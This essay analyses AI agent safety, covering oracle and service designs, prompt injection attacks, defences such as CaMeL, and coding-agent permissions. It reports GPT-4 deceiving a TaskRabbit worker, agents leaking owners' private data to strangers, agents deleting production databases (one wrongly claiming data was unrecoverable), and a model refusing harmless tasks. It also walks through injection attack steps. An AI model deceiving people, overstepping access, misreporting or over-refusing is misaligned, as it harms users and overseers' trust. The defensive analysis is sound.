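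Drexler's book-length report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) turned this into a general picture of advanced AI. It describes general intelligence as a collection of services, such as translation, design and coding, together with the service of developing new ones. A service can use a skill without learning as it works. Drexler saw no reason why software should have to persist and look after itself as animals do. He also thought operators could prevent superintelligent question-answerers from colluding by giving them different knowledge and roles, making them compete to find faults in each other's proposals, and giving the critics no memory of earlier rounds.

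OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after that report. In 2023, Drexler thought his abstract picture had fitted quite well, although he had not anticipated anything like the technology. Language models could work without persistent memory or communication with other models, as he had proposed. But he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, whereas a single model could now translate, summarise and write code.

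In 2019 Drexler had argued that general-purpose agents would offer nothing of value that services didn't. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive case for them, but the generality of language models had made him less confident. He thought the models might make such agents easier to build than he had assumed, and that people would probably build them. He also noted that a model able to imitate many kinds of people could imitate one who wants to conquer the world.

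### What a chatbot had and lacked

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it met several of these requirements without anybody having designed it as an oracle.

| Property | Source | ChatGPT at its release |
|---|---|---|
| Gives advice and leaves action to people | Karnofsky | Yes. Its output was text on a screen |
| Starts each task from a saved copy | Drexler | Yes. The weights were fixed and each new chat began empty |
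| Knows only what its task requires | Drexler | No. Its training text covered almost every subject, including people |
| Shows the calculation behind its advice | Karnofsky | No. When asked for its reasons, it generated more text |

The properties in the first two rows belonged to the chat service, and a developer could change them without modifying the model. Karnofsky had wanted to separate calculation from execution so that programmers could leave execution out. A language model separates them completely because it only produces text. For the same reason, anyone with access to the model could add execution by writing a program that carries out the instructions in that text.

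In the bottom two rows, which describe the model itself, language models never fit the oracle design well. Google Maps can list its routes with a time for each, but a language model has no comparable list of options and scores to display.

*LLMs as a planning overhang* describes a further risk. Useful planners don't threaten anyone by themselves, but their growing abilities become available to agents as soon as agents exist. The essay tentatively concludes that it might be better to speed up agent research and slow down tool-like models, so that agents arrive while there are fewer abilities for them to use. This advice seems doubtful, since it would deliberately bring the dangerous systems forward. The description of the risk was reasonable, though, because developers could build agents directly on top of the chatbots' models.

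### A short program

In June 2020, within weeks of OpenAI offering outside developers access to GPT-3, somebody connected the model to a command line and tried to make it run by itself. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that tested the model for dangerous abilities, made a more careful attempt. It put GPT-4 in a simple agent loop that executed any code the model wrote and let the model reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. In the notation for the agent loop, the evaluators supplied C, Exec and U, and did not change p_w.

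The Alignment Research Center tested whether GPT-4, given a little money and a rented server, could earn more, copy itself to other machines and become harder to shut down. It found the model ineffective at this. In the best-known episode, GPT-4 needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, so it contacted a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal this and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

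An evaluator helped with some of the steps, so the model wasn't operating alone on the internet. But its text led a stranger, who was not one of the people supposed to review its answers, to do something in the world. A tester who had only asked GPT-4 questions would not have seen this. The loop was enough to bring out the behaviour, though it didn't make the model competent at surviving by itself.

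The developer Toran Bruce Richards published AutoGPT as free software on March 30, 2023, about two weeks after GPT-4's public release. A user typed in a name, a role and a few goals, and the program repeatedly prompted GPT-4 for the next step. Each reply contained some reasoning and one command, such as to search the web, write a file or run code. The program executed the command and could store notes in a database for later.

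By default, AutoGPT asked the user to approve each command, but users could turn this off by adding the word "continuous" when starting the program. Thousands of people tried AutoGPT within days, and most found that it repeated itself or lost track of its task. This was weak evidence for the conclusion some observers drew, that language models lacked whatever agency requires, because the program was a few weeks' work around a model that nobody had trained for the job. Later agents used much the same loop with better models.

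### Would the systems stay stateless?

Even if people were going to build agents, it mattered whether those agents would remember anything. In 2023 Gerald Monroe, a software engineer, and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued about this in the comments on the transcript of a podcast interview with Yudkowsky.

Monroe based the case on how large technology companies build web services. They divide a service into small programs that keep nothing between requests. If one crashes, an identical copy can take over, and a request gets the same treatment whatever came before it. Programs that accumulate state are much harder to test, because a fault may appear only after a particular sequence of requests. Monroe expected AI products to follow the same pattern for the same reason. A user would open a session, describe the task and get a result, and the session would close. A longer task could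 continue in a new session, perhaps with a different model, as long as all the necessary information was in readable text.

He also thought this would make AI safer. A system that tries to increase a running total across many sessions, such as money earned or users satisfied, has a reason to seek power. That reason goes away if the system shuts down after each task and may be replaced before the next, because it would not benefit from having more power later.

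Demski said he accepted about 75% of the claim that production systems would avoid building up state, but not 95%. He agreed that stateless designs make safety easier to test. But he expected personal assistants to be an exception, because an assistant that remembers previous conversations is more useful, and he thought makers of entertainment chatbots might also care less about reliability. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began behaving erratically in early 2023, one of the company's first responses was to limit conversation length, which gave Monroe's view some support.

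Both forecasts look fairly good in 2026, since they concern different parts of the system. Monroe was right about the model call, which is still stateless in Anthropic's API and OpenAI's Codex. Demski was right about the products, as ChatGPT began remembering details between conversations in 2024 and other assistants followed. Memory also spread to professional work, in forms such as Claude Code's session logs, although Monroe had expected the strictest discipline there.

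The comparison with web services should have suggested this outcome. Stateless components make a system easier to repair and replace, but the system as a whole can still keep state. An email company's servers may discard each request after answering it, but the user's inbox is still there the next day because it is stored in a database. Monroe himself mentioned that Google's stateless services handle large amounts of user data.

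Demski also argued that a system could gain influence without stored memory. He imagined a ChatGPT of roughly human ability that forgot every conversation and sincerely tried to help. It would often recommend ChatGPT to people who asked for advice, and when OpenAI's staff asked about strategy, it would suggest giving ChatGPT more computing power, since it considered ChatGPT good for people. Over ten years this could add up to a great deal of influence, with no plan carried from one session to the next. Monroe objected that the companies using the system would be the ones gaining power. Demski thought this made little difference to the outcome.

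He added that records of an AI can remain in the world even if the AI keeps none. The Bing chatbot, for example, could search the web and found articles about its own earlier conversations. Monroe suggested dividing the work so that no single system mattered too much. One AI might design a building, a second AI isolated from the first would check the plans, and a third would build it and stop if anything looked unfamiliar. This resembles Drexler's competing critics, and it works only if the checkers fail independently of the designer.

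### Agents whose goals are readable

In 2023, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini accepted that agents would have goals, plans and memories, but argued that agents built from language models would be safer than other kinds because all of these are written in ordinary language. Their example was a set of simulated characters built by Joon Sung Park and colleagues. Each character had a file of memories in English. The scaffold prompted a language model to rate each memory's importance, retrieved relevant memories, and prompted the model to write a plan for the day.

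An AI trained only by reinforcement learning has whatever goals its training produced, stored in millions of numbers that nobody can read. A developer gives a language agent its goal by writing a sentence. The developer can also read the agent's memory file and delete a line that looks wrong, so memory in this design is a safety feature as well as a risk.

One worry is that the language model inside an agent might have its own goals and use the agent to pursue them. Kirk-Giannini replied that the model would first have to work out that a prompt such as "rate the importance of these sentences" came from an agent able to act in the world. It would then have to form a plan for manipulating that agent and store the plan where it could find it again after forgetting everything, without human observers noticing. This seemed too difficult for GPT-4, which answered hundreds of thousands of unrelated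 prompts a day.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that an agent's memory provides the storage. The critic also expected developers to train special versions of language models to behave as agents, which could put goals back into the weights. Kirk-Giannini answered that this would be a different kind of system from the one they had defended. The reply is fair, but it limits their conclusion to a design that developers might not use, and the leading AI companies now train their models on agent tasks. A prompt about a failing test and a list of available commands also makes it fairly obvious that the model receiving it is part of an agent.

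Readable text is helpful only if it reflects what drives the behaviour. Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints about the answers to questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, the hint appeared in its written reasoning only about 25% of the time. Developers also can't read some of the text. For example, OpenAI's API can return a model's reasoning in encrypted form, which the developer's scaffold sends back with the next call. The argument for language agents is therefore strongest for the plain text that the scaffold stores and weakest for the reasoning in between.

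### An oracle to check the agents

In February 2025, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, and his colleagues revived the oracle idea in a proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system would propose theories to explain the available data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Training would reward probabilities that match the evidence, regardless of what people do after reading them. Like Karnofsky's tool, the system is meant to understand the world without having goals of its own.

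Ordinary language models don't meet this description, in Bengio's view, because they learn to imitate people, who have goals, and then to please the people who rate their answers. Scientist AI would treat a human statement as evidence that someone said something, and would ask separately whether it was true. It would also keep several theories in play instead of settling on the likeliest. Writing D for the data and T for a theory, the probability that an action a causes harm is

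P(harm | a, D) = Σ_T P(T | D) × P(harm | a, T)

Suppose one theory has a probability of 0.9 and predicts a 0.1% risk of harm from an action, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and predicts a 30% risk. The weighted average risk is about 3.1%. If the limit were 1%, a system that used only the more likely theory would approve the action, but one that used both would block it.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025, with around $30 million from donors, to build Scientist AI. Going into 2026, its researchers had a design and some supporting theory, but no system that could compete with commercial models. The hardest part is probably computing the sum in the formula. Nobody can list every theory of how the world works, and a neural network that estimates the sum may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

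Gwern's economic objection applies to Scientist AI when it is used alone. It could suggest which experiment to run next, but people would have to run it, and a competitor's agent could run a hundred in the meantime. Bengio responds by proposing to use it as a guardrail as well. A company would keep its agent, and Scientist AI would estimate the risk of each proposed action and block any above a limit. This check is automatic, so it avoids the 50-second wait for a developer's approval.

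But the guardrail would also interrupt safe work. If it wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, more than 99% of runs with 500 safe steps will have at least one false alarm. Even at 0.1%, about 39% will. Raising the limit for blocking an action reduces these interruptions but lets more harmful actions through. The guardrail would also need information about the files, accounts and earlier runs that an action might affect, not just the agent's latest output.

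The guardrail therefore addresses the part of Gwern's objection about slow human overseers. But a company without a guardrail would still save money and avoid false alarms, so its competitors would have a reason to drop theirs unless customers, insurers or the law required them. Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion in 2012, writing that the way to deal with people racing to build agents was to stop them from launching unsafe ones.

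## Tool use and instructions from strangers

A guardrail that judges an agent's actions one at a time needs information about who requested each one, because the same action can be helpful or harmful depending on its source. Forwarding a month of email to an outside address is fine if the user wants it done, but it is theft if the request came from someone who wrote to the user. The source of a request rarely mattered for a chatbot without tools, because the developer and the user wrote nearly everything in its context, as the third assumption says, and it couldn't forward anything. An agent that reads web pages, files and email takes in text from anyone able to publish a page or send a message.

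### One stream of text

Before each call, the scaffold joins several kinds of text into one sequence of tokens:

x = developer's instructions + user's request + results of earlier tool calls

The model computes p_w(· | x) from this sequence, with no separate input recording who wrote which part. The scaffold can put markers around a web page to label it as a tool result, but the markers are also tokens in x, and their effect on the output depends on the model's training. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) calls instructions and data "fundamentally indistinguishable" for this reason. That is too strong as a description of behaviour, since current models ignore most instructions planted in web pages and emails, but nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that they will.

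Older software had a similar problem. Websites used to paste a visitor's text into a database command, and a visitor who typed the right characters could make the database run part of it. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the data separately. A language model has no separate slot for data, and it would be hard to decide what should go in one, because people often want a model to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list.

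Text written by strangers can reach a model through tool descriptions as well as tool results. The scaffold puts a description of each available tool in the context, and many developers connect tools that other people wrote. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these descriptions can affect which tool a model chooses before it has called any.

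The oracle proposals avoided this problem almost by accident, because operators could vet the oracle's read-only module in advance and nobody could add to it afterwards. Web search fetches pages after the task has begun, and strangers may have written some of them for agents to read. Strangers also wrote most of a language model's training text, and an attacker can plant material there too, but that material changes the weights before the model's release. A planted web page goes straight into the context of an agent that is already working.

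### One message in an inbox

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines prompt injection as getting a model or application to treat an attacker's content as instructions. It distinguishes this from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to break its safety rules. The attacker is the user in a direct injection, while in an indirect injection the attacker's text arrives inside something the agent reads. Kai Greshake and colleagues described the indirect kind in 2023 and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which could read web pages.

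Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a safety report from September 2026, gives the example of an attack on an assistant summarising an inbox.

1. The user asks for a summary. The assistant has one tool for reading mail and another for sending it.
2. The model's output asks for the recent messages, and the scaffold fetches them. One comes from an attacker and contains hidden text telling the assistant to forward internal messages to an outside address.
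3. The scaffold adds all the messages to the context, so the next call includes both the user's request and the attacker's.
4. If the attack works, the next output is a tool call that forwards the messages. The mail server accepts it because the assistant has logged in as the user.
5. The model then writes an ordinary summary, and the user notices nothing.

An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim, and it will affect every assistant that follows the instructions in it.

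The attacker's text also stays in the context for the rest of the run, so each later call is another chance for it to work. In Wen and colleagues' tests of undefended agents, instructions that arrived with the first of four tool results succeeded 60.5% of the time, against 15.4% for the second, 5.9% for the third and none for the fourth. Part of this drop may occur because an instruction that needs another tool call can't succeed if it arrives with the last result. If the scaffold saves the text to the agent's memory, it may also enter the context of later runs.

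An injection can also do damage without adding a step to the agent's task. If a user asks the agent to email some notes to the person named in a document, an attacker who can edit the document can change the name. The agent then follows the steps the user expected but sends the notes to the wrong person.

### The confused deputy

The attacker in this example can write to the user but can't read the user's mail. The assistant can do both, and the attack works by using the assistant's permissions. Security engineers call a program in the assistant's position a confused deputy. The programmer Norm Hardy introduced the term in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory so that it could record usage statistics. A user told it to save debugging output to a file in that directory that held billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user didn't have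 permission to write to the file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

Ordinary access controls miss the inbox attack in the same way. The mail server confirms that the assistant has permission to send mail for this user, but nothing checks who told the assistant to send the message.

The damage a prompt injection can do depends on what the agent can do. Stealing data usually requires private data the agent can read, untrusted text that can carry the attacker's instructions, and a channel for sending the data out. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, named this combination the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. Each element is useful and fairly harmless by itself, so a developer who adds tools one at a time can easily end up with all three.

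The outward channel is hard to remove completely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), a paper on defences for businesses, notes that a sandbox that permits email will also let through a plausible-looking email containing secrets. An attacker also may not want to steal anything. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a scenario in which a planted message gets an assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user misses the deadline. An agent that can run commands can do much more damage.

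Meta's "Rule of Two", published in 2025, advises developers to give an agent working without supervision at most two of three things: untrusted input, access to private data or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule is sensible but hard to follow, because people want assistants that have all three, such as one that reads incoming mail, can see the user's calendar and replies to invitations.

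### Agents that obeyed whoever asked

Strangers don't always need to hide their instructions. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues set up six agents using OpenClaw, free software that connects a language model to chat, email, stored memory and a command line. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an owner who controlled it. Two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and four used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks talking to the agents and trying to make them misbehave.

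The agents did most of what non-owners asked, including listing and moving files, unless it looked obviously harmful. One researcher told an agent, Ash, that time was running out and asked for a table of all emails since the day before. Ash supplied 124 records, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and then the full text of nine emails. Another agent, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number from its owner's mail. When asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it, including the number, a bank account and medical details.

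The agents also resisted some attacks. One refused more than 14 versions of a message with fake marks of authority. Two others rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They were right, but they checked by asking the owner's account on Discord, the chat service they used. If the email had been true, the impostor would have controlled that account too. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures exist and didn't estimate how common they are.

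These failures look easier to fix than the inbox attack, because the stranger spoke to the agent directly and the scaffold knew which account each message came from. OpenClaw tells the model who the owner is in text, and leaves the model to work out what that implies. A scaffold could instead withhold the mail tool whenever someone other than the owner is speaking. That would have stopped Ash and Jarvis, but it wouldn't help when the owner asks for a summary of mail that contains a stranger's instructions.

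Newer models also seem less likely to follow instructions from strangers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an agent doing a browsing task could find a simulated message board with posts urging it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples. GPT-6 Astra engaged with the board in 27% of samples but never followed the instructions.

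### How often injections succeed

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public contest with the security company Gray Swan, several AI companies, and government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants tried about 272,000 attacks on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including some against every model. In most scenarios an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it.

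VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and OpenAI published results for its own models in September.

| Model and test | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public contest | Each counted separately | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, public contest | Each counted separately | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 1 | 17.8% |
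| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, collected attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, collected attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

The tests differ too much to rank the models against each other. Opus 4.6, for example, faced different attacks in a different setting from Opus 4.5, so the results don't mean it was a worse model. Its results range from 0% to 78.6% depending on what it was operating.

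Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed, but the chance doesn't rise as fast as the single-attempt rate suggests. If each attempt on the graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 95% of the time within 15 attempts, and almost always within 200. The actual figure after 200 was 78.6%, so some cases must have resisted nearly every attempt while others failed quickly. Results in the contest were also uneven. Attackers broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, but Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

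The results also depend on whether attackers could adapt. Contestants saw the conversation beforehand, knew which action they had to cause, and could revise an attack after each reply. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks of this kind. OpenAI's test used 1,810 attacks already collected in Gray Swan's contests, so nobody adjusted them to get past Astra. A determined attacker would probably do better than 8.5% in 15 tries, since adaptive attacks have repeatedly beaten defences that stopped nearly all fixed ones.

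The contest's average success rates are also misleading because they include all the failed drafts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they had originally fooled, at least half worked again. An attacker who sends a thousand untested emails to assistants running on Opus 4.5 might expect about five successes, at a rate of 0.5%. One who first finds a working attack by experimenting on their own account could expect far more, although real inboxes vary, unlike the contest's. The 44 collected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time.

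Agents can sometimes resist malicious instructions from strangers. Willison (2026) describes a challenge in which people emailed an OpenClaw assistant running on Opus 4.6 to try to make it leak a secret, and nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate was probably below 0.05%. However, the assistant had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands because of an email, and it was guarding one known secret. The result may not apply to an assistant that answers questions and accepts invitations, because it can't treat every request in an email as an attack.

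### Training models to rank their instructions

AI companies have mainly responded by training models to give sources different levels of authority. The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from tools has no authority of its own. The training includes cases where these sources conflict, and rewards the model for following the higher-ranked one while still finishing the task. OpenAI generates many of the attacks used in this training with GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models.

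Training works better against attacks from users than against attacks in documents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded, compared with 3.77% of indirect ones. This makes sense because a user's message has a fixed place in the ranking, while a model reading a document has to separate the parts that help with the task from the parts that try to change it. GPT-6 Astra reduced the indirect figure to 0.21%, but GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and the test, so the result mainly shows how Astra handles the kinds of attack GPT-Red produces. The fall from 27.0% to 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence of how Astra handles attacks devised by other people.

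This approach makes a bad output less likely but doesn't rule it out, and nobody can list the inputs that will still cause one. In the contest, attackers also beat Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained specifically to follow the user and ignore instructions in retrieved text. OpenAI still describes prompt injection as an open challenge in an article on hardening the agent in its Atlas browser.

Training only slightly reduces an agent's usefulness, since the agent can still read anything and change its plan as it goes. The main drawback is excessive suspicion. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks on a benchmark adapted from AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for prompt injection. They suspect that the model associated the benchmark's surroundings with attacks, in which case it might refuse less often in ordinary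 use.

### Making the plan before reading

In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed CaMeL, which is designed to limit the harm when the model is fooled. It builds on Willison's earlier idea of dividing the work between two models.

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program, in a restricted form of the Python language, that sets out which tools to call and in what order.
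2. An interpreter runs the program. It stores tool results in variables, and the privileged model never sees what is in them.
3. When the program needs to make sense of some text, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each value came from and can check a security policy before every tool call.

For the inbox summary, the program would fetch the messages, have the quarantined model summarise them and show the result to the user. The program never calls the sending tool, so nothing in the messages can cause it to send anything. In effect, CaMeL restores the third assumption for the privileged model, whose context holds only text from the user and the developer. This depends on the tool descriptions being trustworthy, because a malicious description from an outside supplier would still reach the privileged model, which makes the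 plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term control-flow integrity for the guarantee that untrusted text can't add a tool call the plan didn't allow for, however persuasive the text is and however the attacker adapts. But if the plan is to pay an invoice when it appears genuine, a forged invoice can still trigger the payment. Untrusted text can also cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, which the user may act on.

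The security policies in step 4 deal with altered inputs. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes an injection that changes a recipient's address. The plan stays the same, but the interpreter has recorded that the address came from an untrusted document and can refuse to send private data there. This resembles an old remedy for the confused deputy problem, attaching permissions to particular files and data instead of giving a program one broad set. The policies protect only against attacks that their writers anticipated. *Operationalizing CaMeL* adds that some features of Python make programs hard to check before they run, which weakens guarantees about where data can go.

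CaMeL makes agents less useful. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with five models on 112 professional tasks that required several agents to work together. It lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. The privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before any output exists, so developers must document the exact format in advance. Many tasks are also hard to plan without seeing intermediate results. The coding agent that repaired auth.ts, for example, chose its edit after reading the test failures. Under CaMeL, the quarantined model could write the new code, but the agent could follow up an unexpected clue in an error message only if the original plan had allowed for it.

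AgentSys, a system by Wen and colleagues, lets the main agent change its plan during a run but hands each tool call to a worker agent with a separate context. The worker reads the web page or email and returns only a few values in a format fixed beforehand, so the rest of the text never enters the main agent's context. On AgentDojo, 0.78% of attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 64.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 63.5% for an agent without defences. With separate contexts and no further checks, 2.19% of attacks succeeded, so the separation provides most of the protection. Unlike CaMeL, AgentSys lets values from untrusted text influence which tool the main agent calls next, so its security has to be measured and can't be proved from the design alone.

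### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents, in which one coordinated the work, one read a database and one sent messages. They asked the system to send a summary of some job applicants to a coworker, Julie, on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

The first two agents followed their plans. The coordinator then included the summary, with the planted instruction, in its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so its privileged model processed the attacker's words and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. All three agents had worked as designed. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the same thing can happen in any hierarchy of two or more such agents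 if at least one tool returns untrusted data.

Their remedy gives agents two channels for talking to each other, one for instructions and one for data. The interpreter keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instruction channel, and the receiving agent's privileged model can't read the data channel. Much the same separation protected databases, and here it is applied between agents because it isn't available inside a model. They ran 949 attacks against each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and none with the two channels. The two channels also lowered the agents' success on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points.

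The test shows less benefit from CaMeL for the strongest models. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks and Fable 5 failed 1.5% of the time, so a company using CaMeL would give up more than a tenth of its agents' successful work to prevent attacks that rarely or never succeeded in the test. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as immunity. A bank whose agents can transfer money has good reason to accept that loss in return for a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks somebody has already thought of, though most people who want help with their email probably won't find it worthwhile.

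## Code execution and the missing human reader

An agent can do serious damage without any attacker, because a model can misunderstand its user. In a chat, the user can ignore the resulting bad answer. That protection depends on the second assumption, that output does nothing until a person acts on it. When a scaffold runs commands automatically, a mistake can take effect before anyone has read it.

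### How text becomes an action

Very little code separates a model's output from its effects. When a reply contains a tool call, the scaffold in Educated Guesswork's tutorial looks up the tool's name in a list of functions and runs the matching function with the inputs the model wrote. If there is no match, it raises an error.

That code doesn't check what the user wanted. When a user asked the tutorial's agent for the temperature without naming a room, the model filled in "living room" and the scaffold ran the call. In a later example, the model turned on the heat without specifying a room, which the tool's description listed as required. A stricter scaffold could reject the second call for its missing input. But "living room" is a valid input, so a format check wouldn't reveal that the user never mentioned it.

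A single-purpose tool limits the damage a model can do. A heating tool, for example, can at worst overheat a room. A shell, the program that carries out typed commands on a computer, can do anything the account it runs under may do. A model with a shell can delete files, install software, write and run new programs, or log in to other services with saved passwords. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use whatever files, credentials and network connections its environment offers. On a developer's laptop, the agent's code may have the same access as the developer.

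The oracle designers ruled out giving their systems manipulators, but a shell is a general-purpose manipulator for anything connected to a computer. They also expected people to read an answer before acting on it. Jing and colleagues similarly want planning and action to be separate enough that a check can delay or block an unsafe decision.

In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, and it normally can't edit the source code until the user approves. The user then chooses whether to review each edit or let the agent make edits without review. But the user has approved only a description of the work. The agent generates the actual commands afterward, and they may differ from what the plan led the user to expect.

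### What two coding agents do without asking

When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, the tool still asked by default before every file write and shell command, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans. By late November, its documentation listed auto mode as the starting mode on every plan for sessions in a terminal or VS Code, with exceptions such as organisations set up to handle health data.

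In Claude Code's auto mode, most file edits inside the project go ahead immediately. Most shell commands go to a second model, called the classifier, which allows or blocks them. Its default rules block production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage, and irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. When Claude Code recognises a command to delete the whole disk or the user's home directory, it shows a prompt in the terminal and refuses the command if nobody responds within two minutes.

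OpenAI's Codex relies more on where an action takes effect. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system by default blocks Codex's commands from accessing the network or writing outside the project folder and temporary folders. Codex can edit files and run commands within those limits but must ask before going beyond them. The folder holding the version history is read-only, and Codex recommends a read-only mode for projects without version control.

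| Action | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, default mode |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a source file in the project | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| Run the project's tests | Goes ahead if the classifier allows it | Goes ahead inside the sandbox |
| Change a file elsewhere on the computer | Goes ahead if the classifier allows it | Asks the user |
| Run a command that needs the internet | Goes ahead if the classifier allows it | Asks the user |

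Neither default requires a person to read an edit before it reaches the project's files. Codex used to offer a stricter policy that required approval for every change, even inside the sandbox. OpenAI retired it in August, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), but users can still write rules that require approval for particular commands.

### Accidents without an attacker

The best-known accident happened in July 2025 to Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was building an app with an agent from the coding company Replit. By his account, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the agent still had write access to the live database, and it ran a command that erased records of about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It then told Lemkin that the data was unrecoverable, but he restored it with Replit's rollback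 feature.

In April 2026 an agent running in the code editor Cursor on a Claude Opus model deleted the production database of the startup PocketOS. Smith (2026) writes in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* that the agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code. It used the key to delete the database and the backups. The founder, Jer Crane, said that three months of customer data had disappeared. He blamed Cursor and Claude, but Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* that many people online blamed Crane.

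Three months later, Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's production database for a test one and destroyed it. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that backups recovered only part of the data and presents the case as a lesson in the danger of unlimited access rights.

In September, Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, as Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause. A junction is a Windows folder that points to another folder, so a command that empties one can delete files elsewhere. At that speed, most of the damage would be done before a person understood what was happening.

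Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that an agent with access to a production server erased a finished season, leaving the show unable to air.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes several accidents from the company's own records. When a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), it issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. This is the same kind of mistake as filling in "living room", but with worse consequences.

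Many public accounts come from the people who lost the data, and nobody knows how many sessions end without trouble for each one that makes the news. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agents' own explanations, including the PocketOS agent's apology, are also weak evidence.

### The mistake and the permission

Anthropic distinguishes two kinds of error behind such accidents. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve of, for example by using a password it found. An agent can also make an honest mistake about what an action will affect. The PocketOS accident looks like overeagerness, while Opus 5's confusion of two databases looks like an honest mistake.

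Lemkin's agent and Opus 5 both made bad mistakes, but those mistakes caused damage because the models had too much access. If Lemkin's agent had been able to write only to a copy of the database, its command would have erased the copy. Replit later began separating development databases from live ones. If Opus 5 had lacked write access to the production database, its mistake would probably have produced an error message.

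Narrower permissions would help less with the request to clean up old branches. An agent whose job includes deleting shared branches needs permission to delete them, and the mistake was in judging whether the user wanted that. A better model, or a question to the user, would help more.

Better models make accidents rarer, but a company that runs many agents gives them many chances to go wrong. If an agent makes a destructive mistake once in every 100,000 commands, a company whose agents run 10,000 commands a day should expect one about every ten days. Whether the mistake destroys an afternoon's work or the customer database depends largely on the agents' permissions.

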